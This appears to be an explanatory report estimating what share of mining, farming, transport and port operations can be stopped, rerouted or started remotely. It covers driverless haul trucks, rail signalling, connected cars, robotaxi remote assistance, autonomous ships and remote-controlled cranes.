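A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a crusher, stockpile or waste dump. Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* (2018) describes the two programs the Japanese manufacturer uses to direct these trips. Dispatch tracks every vehicle and assigns each truck a place to load and a place to dump. FrontRunner guides the truck along a mapped course and manages traffic at junctions. The truck finds its position with GPS, gyroscopes, radar and lasers, and exchanges messages with the control room over Wi-Fi or a cellular network.

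The people in the control room set up the digging and dumping locations, watch the screens and talk to crews in the pit, but they rarely steer anything. Komatsu's software subsidiary told Equipment World that a good operator could handle up to 30 trucks. Operators redirect a truck by changing its assignment, and the truck then takes another route. It can go anywhere on the mine's digital map, but not outside the mapped area.

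The driverless trucks at a Rio Tinto mine in the Pilbara have lasers and radar at the front and rear. If a large rock falls off one truck, the next detects it and stops, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, an account of a visit to the mine. Some trucks stopped only because the road was rough. Vehicles with drivers carry high-accuracy GPS, and the system draws a virtual bubble around each one, which driverless trucks slow or stop to avoid.

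People in the pit can also stop the trucks. Every vehicle in the Komatsu system has an emergency button that stops all the driverless trucks at once. In Caterpillar's equivalent system, each person who enters the driverless zone carries a stop device, according to the company's *Safely boosting your bottom line*.

A driverless truck stops when it loses its signal, so a mine can lose production just because a radio mast fails. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises that if part of the system fails, it should shut down to a safe condition. The water valve described earlier instead holds its last position, and water keeps flowing.

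Restarting can be harder. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that stopped when a communications trailer failed. The mine sent two operators to drive them away by hand, but the trucks had stopped only because other vehicles nearby had lost their signal. When somebody deactivated the last of those vehicles, its bubble disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns and drove off, following their previous instructions. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear. The trucks could evidently restart without anyone touching them, but the people involved had misunderstood what state the trucks were in.

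### What a controller in Perth can do

Rio Tinto, BHP, Fortescue and Roy Hill all have remote operations centres in Perth, more than 1,000 km from their Pilbara mines. Western Australia produced more than a third of the world's iron ore in 2019, according to the Government of Western Australia's *FMG drives high-tech frontier*, and these four companies account for nearly all of the state's output.

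Rio Tinto's centre has the widest reach. The BBC reported that it covers 17 mines and more than 360 driverless trucks, about 84% of the company's trucks at those mines. Each controller handles roughly 25 trucks, so about fifteen people on a shift can handle them all. Rio Tinto's *Automation* says that one person in Perth can plan a whole shift's drilling for up to eight rigs at several mines.

On Rio Tinto's railway, staff in Perth set a train's route, and computers on the train and in the centre then drive it to port, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. The trains are 2.4 km long, and the network has about 200 locomotives. Perth staff also control parts of the processing plants and ports. Rio Tinto's *Gamers become miners* describes a plant operator who uses what looks like a games console to break rocks at a crusher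 1,500 km away.

The other companies' centres vary in how much they control. BHP's *Celebrating 10 years of remote operations* (2023) says that its centre operates trains, trucks and drill rigs, and that the company had begun automating its shiploaders. But BHP had no plans at the time to automate its railway, according to International Mining's *BHP's WAIO celebrates a decade of its Perth IROC*. Its controllers can presumably stop or reroute a train by changing the signals, while a driver on board drives it.

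According to the state government, Fortescue's centre operated trucks and drills in 2020 but only monitored the processing plants and port. So "run from Perth" can describe quite different degrees of remote control at neighbouring mines.

Roy Hill has coordinated its mine-to-port work from Perth for more than a decade, according to Shahid's *Roy Hill enters second decade of running Pilbara ore mine from Perth* (2026). The company converted its 78 driverless trucks from ordinary ones. By November 2026 they had moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

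The ore leaves these mines by rail, so if the trains stop, the stockpiles at the mine fill up and eventually the trucks have nowhere to tip their loads. The port can keep loading ships from its own stockpile, so it might be days before a railway stoppage halts the mines, and longer before it affects customers.

### What share of mining trucks can drive themselves?

The market research company GlobalData publishes the most widely quoted counts. S&P Global (2023) cited its figure of nearly 1,600 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in May 2023. Mining Technology, a trade publication, gave these figures for July 2025:

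| Country | Autonomous haul trucks | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,090 | 55% |
| Australia | 1,024 | 27% |
| Canada | 344 | 9% |
| Chile | 208 | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 166 | 4% |
| World | 3,832 | 100% |

GlobalData counted 5,684 autonomous mining trucks worldwide by July 2026, including 3,843 in China, in *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). A year earlier, the forecast was close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The new total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have a driver, so it is an upper limit on the number running without one.

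These counts are less precise than they look. GlobalData put Australia's total at 975 in May 2023, but Mining Technology gives 882 for that November. Australian mines probably didn't scrap 93 of their newest trucks in six months, so GlobalData may have changed what it counted. Figures for individual companies can also be years out of date. Rio Tinto's website gives "more than 130" driverless trucks, and Rollins repeated this in a 2026 article in the trade publication Skillings. Mining Technology had already counted 305 in July 2025, and the BBC had reported more than 360.

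The total number of trucks is even harder to estimate. The end-2024 edition of GlobalData's *Global Surface Mining Equipment* gives 155,976 active machines at surface mines, of which 61%, or about 95,000, were trucks. GlobalData's figure for the end of 2025 is 216,615 machines, which implies about 134,000 trucks, but mines can't plausibly have added nearly 40,000 trucks in a year.

The regional shares suggest an explanation. Including idle machines, the Asia-Pacific region had 45% of 173,885 machines in the first estimate and 60% of 240,313 in the second:

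Asia-Pacific: from about 78,000 to about 144,000

rest of the world: about 96,000 both times

Almost all of the increase in GlobalData's total was in Asia-Pacific, where it says China dominates the count. GlobalData probably found Chinese machines that it had missed before. If so, the newer total is the better denominator, and the share is 4.2% (5,684 out of 134,000). The older total would give 6.0%.

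*Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) also reports 4.2%, but for a wider group of machines that includes drills and underground vehicles, some of which a person steers from a distance. Ten mines had 30% of this equipment.

The share would be somewhat higher if measured by carrying capacity. If the driverless trucks average 90 tonnes in China and 250 tonnes elsewhere, and all mining trucks average 100 tonnes, the driverless trucks would have about 6% of the world's capacity. They also tend to work longer hours. Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks ran about 700 hours more than a conventional truck in 2018.

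Mining Technology reported in an earlier article that Australia had about 5,994 mining trucks of all kinds, so around 17% were driverless by July 2025. GlobalData's head of mining research gave a more cautious estimate of "well over 10%". The world average of 4% is therefore a poor guide to any particular mine or mineral.

Other mining machines can also be directed from a distance. Some underground mines use tele-remote loaders, which a person drives by video from a safer place. By 2024, there were more than 1,000 driverless or tele-remote trucks and loaders underground. Many mines with ordinary trucks have conveyors, crushers and pumps that operators can stop from a control room, and if the crusher stops, the drivers soon have nowhere to take the ore.

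A reasonable guess is that operators away from the mine could stop 10–25% of world mining output by value, excluding oil and gas. The Pilbara alone probably accounts for about 5%, if iron ore is around a seventh of the value of everything mined. The range allows for remote centres elsewhere, but no survey directly supports it. Operators could probably redirect 5–15%, because sending ore to another crusher or train requires control of more equipment than stopping production does.

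### Work that still needs a crew at the mine

The Rio Tinto mine that the BBC visited had more than 50 driverless trucks, but about 400 people were still on site. People still operated the excavators, loaders and bulldozers. Komatsu and Caterpillar were developing versions without operators, and Komatsu had tested a remote-controlled shovel.

A controller can remotely send 50 empty trucks to the excavators, but the trucks will wait there until loading crews fill them. If the mine were completely stopped and nobody was there, operators in Perth could perhaps move ore that was already in stockpiles, but probably couldn't dig much more. Operators could probably start less than 5% of world mining this way.

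The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) lists other jobs that bring people into a driverless zone: inspecting the workplace and the machines, making repairs, maintaining the roads and driving service vehicles. Moving operators out of the pit can also make some faults harder to catch, because nobody is there to hear, smell or feel a machine going wrong.

Small jobs can interrupt the whole operation. S&P Global reported that BHP had been sending highly qualified staff out every second or third day to clean solar panels with a bucket and broom. The panels power the communications towers that keep the trucks running. The head of a company that makes panel-cleaning robots said that mines had to restrict production to let people in. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is plausible.

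### Tractors that steer, report, lock or drive themselves

Farm machinery makers sell several features under the heading of precision farming, and most of them don't allow remote operation.

| Feature | What somebody far away can do | Is a driver needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic steering | Nothing, by itself | Yes |
| Data connection | See the machine's position, fuel and faults, and often send it a field plan | Yes |
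| Remote lock | Prevent the machine from starting or working normally | Yes |
| Driverless operation | Start, stop and sometimes redirect the machine | No, once it is set up in the field |

Automatic steering uses a satellite receiver to keep a tractor on a straight line, usually to within a few centimetres. The driver stays in the cab to watch the plough or planter and deal with blockages. Automatic steering saves fuel, seed and effort, but it doesn't let a person elsewhere send the tractor to another field.

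The US Agriculture Department found that 70% of large-scale crop farms (those with gross cash farm income of at least $1 million a year) and 52% of midsize ones ($350,000 to $1 million) used automatic steering in 2023. Small farms, which make up more than four-fifths of all US farms, use it much less. A large part of American crop output therefore comes from tractors that steer themselves, but almost none comes from tractors without drivers.

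Connected machines are also common on large farms. In 2022 Deere, the biggest American maker of farm machinery, set a target of 1.5 million connected machines by 2026, including construction equipment. The target includes machines that only send data. There is also no reliable world total to compare it with, because old tractors stay in use for decades.

A remote lock lets someone disable a machine but not operate it. In 2022, for example, a dealer in Ukraine locked stolen machines after they had been taken to Russia. Some locks take effect only when the machine next starts, so they wouldn't stop a tractor that is already running. No maker appears to publish how many machines it could lock.

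The harm from remotely locking a farm machine depends on when it happens. A combine harvester may work for only a few weeks a year, and a farmer who can't use it in January loses nothing. But during the harvest, a week's delay and some heavy rain could ruin much of a crop. The importance of the remotely operable share varies more with the season in farming than in most other sectors.

Driverless tractors are on sale, but they do a narrow range of work. Deere introduced one in 2022 for breaking up soil after the harvest. The farmer takes it to the field, sets it up and starts it from a phone. The farmer can then leave, watch the tractor through its cameras and stop it remotely. Somebody still has to refuel it, clear blockages and move it to the next field. Nobody seems to publish a national count of such tractors in use.

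### Water, milk and greenhouses

Farm equipment that stays in one place is easier to operate remotely than a tractor. A centre pivot, for example, is a long sprinkler pipe on wheels that turns slowly around a fixed point. If its control panel has a modem, a farmer can use a phone to start it, stop it or change its speed, and the speed affects how much water the crop gets. Farmers can also control the valves on many drip systems by phone.

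Most of the world's irrigated land doesn't use either. A farmer opens gates by hand, and water runs along channels and floods the field. Any remote control there is mainly at the pumps or canal gates that supply hundreds of farms. A canal operator could cut off the whole district but couldn't choose which fields get water.

Cows enter a milking robot when they choose, and a mechanical arm attaches the cups to the udder. The farmer can usually change settings or stop the robot over a network. But if a cow kicks off a cup or a hose splits, the robot sends an alert and somebody has to come. Cows need milking about once a day or more, and a farm with robots may have no other equipment or staff to milk the herd.

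Climate-controlled greenhouses accept the widest range of commands. In *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems*, Vakhnovskyi (2026) describes his own company's control platform, which more than 30 American facilities use. A typical growing zone has 20–40 sensors and 8–15 actuators, including heating and cooling units, lamps, water valves, fertiliser pumps and carbon dioxide valves. Growers can change the settings from a website or phone. As at the water station, the local controller keeps working if the connection fails.

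When equipment stops, some farms suffer harm much sooner than others. Some indoor farms grow plants with their roots hanging in a mist, and Vakhnovskyi says these crops fail within minutes if the irrigation stops. A field of wheat could probably go days without irrigation.

No survey measures what share of world farm output is produced using these systems. The estimates below come from multiplying rough assumptions, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

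| Equipment | Assumptions | Share of world farm output |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely controlled irrigation | Irrigated crops are a quarter of farm output, a fifth of that uses sprinklers or drip systems, and a quarter of those have remote control | About 1% |
| Milking robots | 60,000 robots milk 60 cows each and produce 4% of cows' milk, which is a tenth of farm output | About 0.4% |
| Climate-controlled greenhouses | Greenhouses of all kinds produce 2% of farm output, and a quarter of that comes from ones with remote control | About 0.5% |

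Sixty thousand robots would milk 3.6 million cows, a little over 1% of the world's dairy cows. Their share of the world's milk would be higher, because farms with robots keep high-yielding breeds, which can give three times as much milk as the average cow.

Pig and poultry sheds may matter more than all three. Many large sheds have automatic ventilation, heating and feeding, and some owners can change the settings from a phone. Pigs and poultry make up a larger share of world farm output than greenhouse crops do, and if the fans stop in hot weather, the animals in a crowded shed can die within hours. Nobody seems to have counted how many sheds accept remote commands. With these sheds and lockable machines included, perhaps 3–10% of world farm output depends on equipment that someone could stop from a distance.

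### Where farms are small

About five in six of the world's farms are smaller than two hectares, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has estimated that these farms produce around a third of the world's food. Many of their farmers plant and harvest by hand or with animals. Others hire a tractor for a few days a year, often an old one with no data connection. In much of sub-Saharan Africa and parts of South Asia, a network command could therefore stop almost none of the field work.

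However, some companies sell solar-powered water pumps to small farmers on credit and can switch a pump off remotely if the customer misses a payment. Even if the farm has no other powered machine, its irrigation would count as 100% stoppable. Firms that hire out tractors fit them with trackers, and some may also be able to immobilise the tractors. Equipment that can be stopped remotely could spread to small farms well before driverless tractors do.

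These differences don't show up in a national average. Suppose a country's large farms produce 40% of its farm output and small farms produce the rest. If 25% of the large farms' output and 1% of the small farms' output depend on equipment that can be stopped remotely, the national share is 10.6%, even though hardly any of the country's farmers own such equipment.

### Why one owner can automate a mine

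A mining company can change everything a driverless truck depends on. When the American company Freeport-McMoRan converted its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, it built a command centre, improved the communications network, widened the roads and set up a separate zone for the 33 driverless trucks, according to Rollins. The company, which paid for the whole conversion and kept the savings, also moved more than 200 drivers to other jobs.

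A farmer who buys a driverless tractor may not control the road between two fields, the local mobile network or the footpath beside the hedge. Australian farm groups have borrowed safety ideas from mining, and their *Code of Practice* (2021) for farm machinery acknowledges Western Australia's 2015 mining code. But a mine can put barriers and signs around its driverless zone and keep out anyone without training, which is much harder on a farm where people live.

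The financial case is also weaker for tractors. Suppose a mining truck runs for 6,000 hours a year and its drivers cost $100 an hour, including flights and lodging. Replacing them saves $600,000 a year, so a system that costs $1 million per truck pays for itself in about 20 months, ignoring the wages of controllers and technicians. A tractor that runs for 600 hours a year with a driver at $30 an hour saves only $18,000 a year, so even a $100,000 system would take more than five years to pay for itself. If the owner drives the tractor, there may be no wage to save.

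Even when one company owns a whole site, its machines may not all work with the same automation system. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, owns the Salobo copper mine and can redesign its roads, but Krishnan, also in Skillings, reports that only the mine's 19 Komatsu 930E trucks are driverless. The Caterpillar trucks still have drivers because they can't work with Komatsu's system. Many farms have the same problem because they use a tractor from one maker and a planter from another.

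The size of the operation matters as well. A quarry with four trucks also has one owner, but it would have to spread the cost of a control room and network over just four trucks, while Rio Tinto can spread it over several hundred. GlobalData tracked driverless or tele-remote equipment at almost 300 mines in 2025, a small minority of the world's mines.

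## How much of transport can be stopped, started or rerouted from a distance?

A mining company usually owns both its trucks and the roads they run on. On public railways, roads and waterways, one organisation often controls the route while others own the vehicles, so a remote command can act on the route or the vehicle. Remote signallers can stop most of the world's trains and choose their tracks, but can start hardly any. Manufacturers could probably disable a few per cent of road vehicles remotely, and remote staff can get only a tiny fraction of all road vehicles moving. Onboard crews control where nearly all aircraft and ships go.

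### Moving a vehicle, blocking its path and telling its driver

An operator can control a vehicle remotely by commanding its motor, brakes or steering, or by changing or blocking its path. For example, the operator might close a canal lock gate or move a set of points, the short movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. Telling the driver where to go doesn't count as remote operation, just as phoning a power station doesn't.

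Instructions can stop traffic very effectively even when the vehicles cannot be operated remotely. On 11 September 2001, American controllers told civilian aircraft to land, and about 4,500 were on the ground within a few hours. Pilots landed all of them, so the remotely operable share was zero. Similarly, a control room can turn hundreds of city traffic lights red, but drivers have to brake.

No agency seems to publish the share of traffic that responds to remote commands. The figures below are rough global estimates. "Start" means setting a vehicle moving without any action by people on board.

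| Mode | Stop | Redirect | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-line rail | 60–90% | 40–75% | under 1% |
| Metros | 85–98% | 80–95% | 9–13% |
| Road | 2.5–10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Air | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Sea | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

### Points and signals

In a modern German signal box, the signaller sets points and signals on a computer screen with a mouse, according to Deutsche Bahn's *Fakten zu ETCS und Stellwerken im Bahnbetrieb*. The signaller chooses where the route begins and ends, and safety logic called an interlocking checks that no other train is using the route. Motors then move the points and lock them in place before the signal clears. A train can't steer, so it follows the points whatever the driver intends. But the signaller can send it only where there is track, and the interlocking prevents points from being moved under a train.

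In the oldest railway signal boxes, a signaller pulls levers that move points a few hundred metres away through rods and wires. This isn't remote operation, because the signaller has to be beside the line. Many railways are replacing these boxes with regional control centres, but few publish how much of their route the centres cover.

France has 11 such centres, according to SNCF Réseau's *Centralised network control streamlines rail traffic*. The company, which runs the national network, began moving the work of 1,500 signal boxes into them in 2011. It says data from the 1,500 boxes now goes through the centres, but also that all the boxes will "eventually" be connected, so some probably can't take commands yet. Control centres have run the high-speed lines from the start, so those lines give a minimum for the share of the network that can be run remotely. According to the Assemblée nationale,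 the lower house of the French parliament, they make up 2,700 km of the 28,072 km network, or about 10%.

The Autorité de régulation des transports' *Avis n° 2026-037 du 7 mai 2026* (2026), an opinion from the French transport regulator, describes an investment plan that would bring nearly the whole rail network under central control by 2042. The plan needs an extra €1.8 billion a year at 2028 prices. The average age of French signalling equipment rose from 27.6 to 28.5 years in 2025, so replacement isn't keeping up with ageing.

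The share also depends on whether it is measured by route length or by traffic. France's core rail network makes up 61% of the route length but carries 90% of the traffic.

Britain had more than 10,000 signal boxes in the 1900s. About 800 were left when Network Rail, the country's rail infrastructure company, described in Global Railway Review a plan to control the entire network from 12 centres within 15 to 30 years. *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), from the Office of Rail and Road, the British rail regulator, says that control of a "significant portion" of the main line, for which it gives no percentage, is moving to the 12 centres, but that Network Rail has stopped short of moving all of it.

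Cost is probably the main reason some lines are still signalled locally. Rail UK's *Railway signals in Middlesbrough now controlled from York after successful reliability upgrade* describes a £45 million project that renewed about six miles of signalling and moved control from two nineteenth-century boxes to York. That expense would be hard to justify on a quiet branch line with a few trains a day. The Netherlands, which is small and has very busy lines, runs nearly all of its main network from about a dozen centres.

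Counting only central control understates remote operation, because an electric signal box outside any regional centre may still work points 30 km away. The 40–75% range for redirecting trains allows for these boxes and for countries such as India, where many stations still have their own staff to set the points.

### Brakes that act on a red signal

On a line with no other protection, a red signal stops a train only if the driver obeys it. With automatic train protection, equipment on the train applies the brakes if the driver passes a red signal or approaches it too fast.

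British main-line trains have a basic automatic braking system. The Office of Rail and Road estimates that it removed about 85% of the risk from trains passing red signals, although engineers fitted it only at the more dangerous signals and junctions. At the others, stopping still depends on the driver. Drivers can also reset the equipment after it has braked the train and carry on without the signaller's permission, which the regulator calls "reset and go". The latest equipment makes this harder. The London Underground has long used a simpler device at many signals. If a train passes a red, an arm beside the track strikes a lever on the train and the brakes come on.

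American railways use positive train control, which combines GPS, radio links and computers to stop a train before it hits another, takes a curve too fast or runs through points set the wrong way. By the end of 2020, it was working on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020). That is about 41% of the US network's roughly 140,000 route miles. The law targeted busy main lines and routes that carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals, so the system covers a higher share of traffic. On many of the remaining lines, a dispatcher radios permission to proceed and the crew are responsible for everything else.

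Control rooms can also stop electric trains by switching off the current in the overhead wire or third rail. Electric trains probably carry more than half of the world's rail traffic. Together with train protection on diesel lines, this supports an estimate that 60–90% of rail traffic can be stopped remotely.

Signalling also stops trains when it breaks, because engineers design it to fail that way. Staff then get trains moving again with spoken permissions and written procedures. In France, 14,967 passenger trains were cancelled in 2025 for reasons within SNCF Réseau's control, 38% more than in 2024, and the company blamed signalling failures for 42% of the increase.

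### The stoppages in Poland

In August 2023, somebody stopped trains in Poland by sending the railway's emergency radio signal without permission. More than 20 trains stopped in the Szczecin area at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More incidents followed in other regions. Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) puts the number of trains stopped or delayed that weekend at nearly 100.

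Another 25 trains stopped in four regions on 29 August, with an average delay of 7 minutes, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Poland runs roughly 5,000 passenger trains a day, so the weekend's total was about 1% of one day's trains. Nobody has published how many trains received the signal, so we can't calculate what share of those trains stopped.

The Polish railway disruptions show the limits of this kind of control. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that, according to the infrastructure company PKP PLK, the emergency signal was separate from traffic control and couldn't affect it. Whoever sent the signal could stop trains but couldn't start them or move points. Each train still had a driver, which is probably why most of the delays on 29 August were short.

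### Trains without drivers

Metros are the only part of passenger rail where remote starting is common. The industry classes lines whose trains run with no staff on board as grade of automation 4. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the international public transport association UITP, counts 2,279 km of these lines at the end of 2023, out of 20,453 km of metro worldwide. They make up 11% of the length, 14% of the lines and 9% of the cars. The share of cars is the best measure of capacity of the three, and it is lower than the share of length because driverless lines have fewer cars per kilometre of track.

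The total has grown since then, partly because Riyadh opened six driverless lines, so the estimate of how much can be started remotely is 9% to 13%. When a football match ends, a controller on a driverless line can send extra trains out of the depot without having to find drivers. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* lists quick changes in capacity like this among the main benefits, though the company operates driverless lines and has an interest in promoting them. Staff still have to reach a train that breaks down in a tunnel.

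Many other metro trains accelerate and brake automatically between stations but have an operator on board who closes the doors and presses a button to depart. The control centre can stop such a train but can't start it. The range for stopping metros is much higher than the range for starting them because of these lines, protective signalling and the ability to cut the current.

Driverless trains are very rare on main lines. Rio Tinto's driverless iron ore railway runs through near-empty country with few level crossings, unlike most railways. European main lines still appear to be at the trial stage. Europe's Rail, an EU research partnership, reported a demonstration of automated driving and obstacle detection on a 24 km test line in the Czech Republic, as well as remote-controlled shunting in the Netherlands. It also took part in a demonstration of remote driving in Utrecht.

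### Cars with a data connection

The world has roughly 1.5 billion cars, lorries and buses, and perhaps a quarter have a working data connection, though no public register counts them. Most new cars in Europe, North America and China now have a modem, but cars often last 15 years or more, so the fleet changes much more slowly than new-car sales.

As with tractors, a connection alone doesn't allow a car to be operated remotely. Since 2018, EU law has required new car models to be able to call the emergency services after a crash, but a modem that only does this can't change how the car drives. Other modems send the maker data on faults and mileage. Many cars let owners unlock the doors or turn on the heating from a phone. This is remote operation of the doors and the heater, but it doesn't move the car.

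A smaller group of makers can remotely change how a car drives. In December 2023 Tesla began sending new driver-assistance software to about two million cars in the United States as part of a safety recall, without owners having to visit a garage. Most makers install such updates only while the car is parked, so an update that disabled the car would usually keep it from setting off rather than stop it on the motorway.

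Some cars also accept a direct command to slow down. General Motors has offered this on some American models since 2009. At the request of the police, its staff can gradually cut a stolen car's engine power and prevent the engine from restarting. Lenders in the United States fit devices that block the starter if a borrower misses payments, and security companies in Brazil fit lorries with trackers that can cut the engine after a hijacking. Some makers of electric buses also have remote access to their vehicles.

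If a quarter of the world's vehicles are connected, and 10–40% of those would accept a command or update that disables them, then 2.5–10% of all vehicles could be disabled remotely. Both fractions are guesses. The upper end counts every car whose maker could write disabling software, although hardly any maker has tried this on a whole fleet and it is unknown how many cars would respond. Probably well under 2.5% of vehicles could be stopped remotely while moving.

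### Driverless taxis, vans and lorries

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Bloomberg's city figures, collected in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, are consistent with this total. They include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, and add up to at least 3,600 without the smallest cities. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, and reportedly 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

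The United States has about 290 million vehicles, so 4,000 taxis are about one in every 72,000. Counting vehicles understates the taxis' importance, because most private cars are parked nearly all day. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Californians make something like 100 million trips a day, so Waymo carried about one in 2,000, although its cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles were only about one in 14,000 of the state's vehicles. Its share of distance driven would be different again, because Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

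Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai also run driverless taxis, probably several thousand of them. China's small driverless delivery vans, which carry parcels between depots and neighbourhoods, may already number in the tens of thousands. Driverless lorries are much rarer on public roads. The American company Aurora began running them between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but the US probably still has only hundreds, compared with about three million heavy tractor units with drivers. Even if the world had 50,000 driverless road vehicles, they would be about 0.003% of all road vehicles. If each covered ten times the distance of an ordinary vehicle, their share of traffic would be only about 0.03%.

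### What the remote staff do

Remote staff usually advise a driverless taxi rather than steer it. When the car's software can't resolve a situation, such as a lane half closed by roadworks, it sends a question and video to a remote assistant. The assistant might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a path around the cones. The software then checks whether the suggestion is safe and drives the car. Steering a fast car from another city would be dangerous because video takes time to arrive and connections drop out. Some companies drive vehicles remotely, but mainly at low speed.

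Helping a car from a distance still counts as remote operation, as it does for mine trucks, and a dispatcher can also send the car to a different address. But one assistant serves many cars, so this works only if they don't all need help at once.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign for every direction, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stopped in the road while waiting for an answer and blocked streets that were already congested.

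Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each needs an assistant's help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is enough work for about eight assistants, and the company has 12 on duty. Then the lights go out, and each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The 12 assistants can answer 24 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 42 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 37. At any moment, about 88% of the fleet is stopped, even though every car and connection works.

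A single instruction to stop can go to thousands of cars at once, whereas someone has to attend to each stuck car to free it. Waymo suspended its service that evening, directed its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in groups.

### Aircraft

Some airports use air traffic controllers who work elsewhere. Controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, began handling flights at Örnsköldsvik through cameras in 2015, and London City Airport has used controllers more than 100 km away since 2021. A centre in Bodø serves more than a dozen small Norwegian airports. These controllers can switch the runway lights remotely, but they still direct pilots by radio, so a remote tower doesn't make any aircraft remotely operable.

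Air traffic controllers increasingly send pilots text messages instead of speaking to them. On many airliners, a pilot can load a new route from such a message into the flight computer by pressing a few buttons. The pilot still has to accept the new route, and ordinary airliners have no link through which a controller could fly the plane.

Failures on the ground can still stop many flights. On 28 August 2023, Britain's system for processing flight plans failed and controllers had to restrict traffic, which disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers. Like the Jaguar Land Rover halt, the effect was indirect, since no command reached an aircraft. Most remotely flown aircraft are military drones or small civilian ones, and they carry a negligible share of passengers and cargo.

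### Ships

A merchant ship's officers can control its engine and rudder from the bridge, but on nearly all ships nobody on shore can. Coastal traffic centres track ships and advise or instruct them by radio. Shipping companies use satellite links to monitor engines and send new routes, which the officers follow.

Few crewless ships exist. The best known, Norway's *Yara Birkeland*, is a small electric container ship built to carry fertiliser along a short stretch of coast. It started work in 2022 with a crew still on board. *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, 2026) says the number of crewless or remotely operated ships is limited, though successful trials are increasing. A hundred crewless ships would be less than 0.1% of the world's roughly 110,000 merchant ships, and would carry a much smaller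 share of cargo, because the trials mostly involve small vessels on short routes.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the first international code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. It applies to cargo ships and covers navigation, communications, fire safety and remote operations centres. It keeps a human master responsible for the ship at all times, even if the master is on land. Governments are to try out the code before the IMO adopts a mandatory version, which it expects to do by July 2030 and bring into force on 1 January 2032.

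NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that the code applies to remotely operated and autonomous ships even if there are crew on board. A future count of ships under the code would therefore suit a measure of remote operation, but not a measure of how many ships could sail without people.

Inland waterways are easier to control than the open sea because canals have gates. In the Netherlands, staff in control centres operate many locks and lifting bridges while watching them on camera, some from dozens of kilometres away. They can hold up every barge on a canal by leaving a lock closed, without any connection to the barges' engines. But inland vessels carry only a small fraction of the world's waterborne freight, so this hardly changes the estimate for shipping as a whole.

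## How much of port and warehouse work can be controlled remotely?

Ships and lorries still need crews, but software directs nearly everything that happens to their cargo in a large port or warehouse, often by sending instructions to people. At terminals with perhaps 10–15% of the world's container-handling capacity, it also drives some of the machines.

Suppose a container of kettles arrives by ship, bound for a shop 200 km inland. The table shows who does each job along the way. A worker is "directed" if their next task comes from a computer.

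| Step | Highly automated site | Ordinary site |
|---|---|---|
| Unfasten the container on deck | Person alone | Person alone |
| Lift it ashore with a quay crane | Machine, with a person in an office | Directed driver in the cab |
| Carry it to the storage yard | Machine | Directed driver |
| Stack it with a yard crane | Machine | Directed driver in the cab |
| Lower it onto a lorry | Machine, with a person in an office | Directed driver in the cab |
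| Check the lorry out at the gate | Machine, with a clerk in an office | Clerk at the gate |
| Drive to the warehouse | Person alone | Person alone |
| Unload the cartons | Mostly people, some robots | Person alone |
| Put them into storage | Machine | Directed worker |
| Pick the kettles for the shop's order | Directed worker, some robots | Directed worker |
| Load the delivery lorry | Mostly directed workers | Directed worker |
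| Fill the shelf in the shop | Person alone | Person alone |

### Moving the crane driver into an office

At the Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg, the port company HHLA is moving its crane drivers from cabs high above the ship to an office building. HHLA's *Innovative leap in the Port of Hamburg* (2026) reports that about 70 drivers had completed simulator training by January, and that lashers and supervisors also needed retraining. Lashers are the dockworkers who remove the steel rods and locks holding a container on deck before a crane can lift it. By April, three remotely controlled cranes were working and three more had arrived, according to HHLA's *Three additional remote-controlled container gantry cranes for CTA* (2026). The company plans to have 14 by 2030.

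These drivers are usually close to their cranes. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found in 2021 that they worked from centres on the port's premises. But drivers in Fuzhou, China, control cranes from several kilometres away, according to Xinhua. Most of these terminals, like many factories, can be run from a desk, though not necessarily one in another city.

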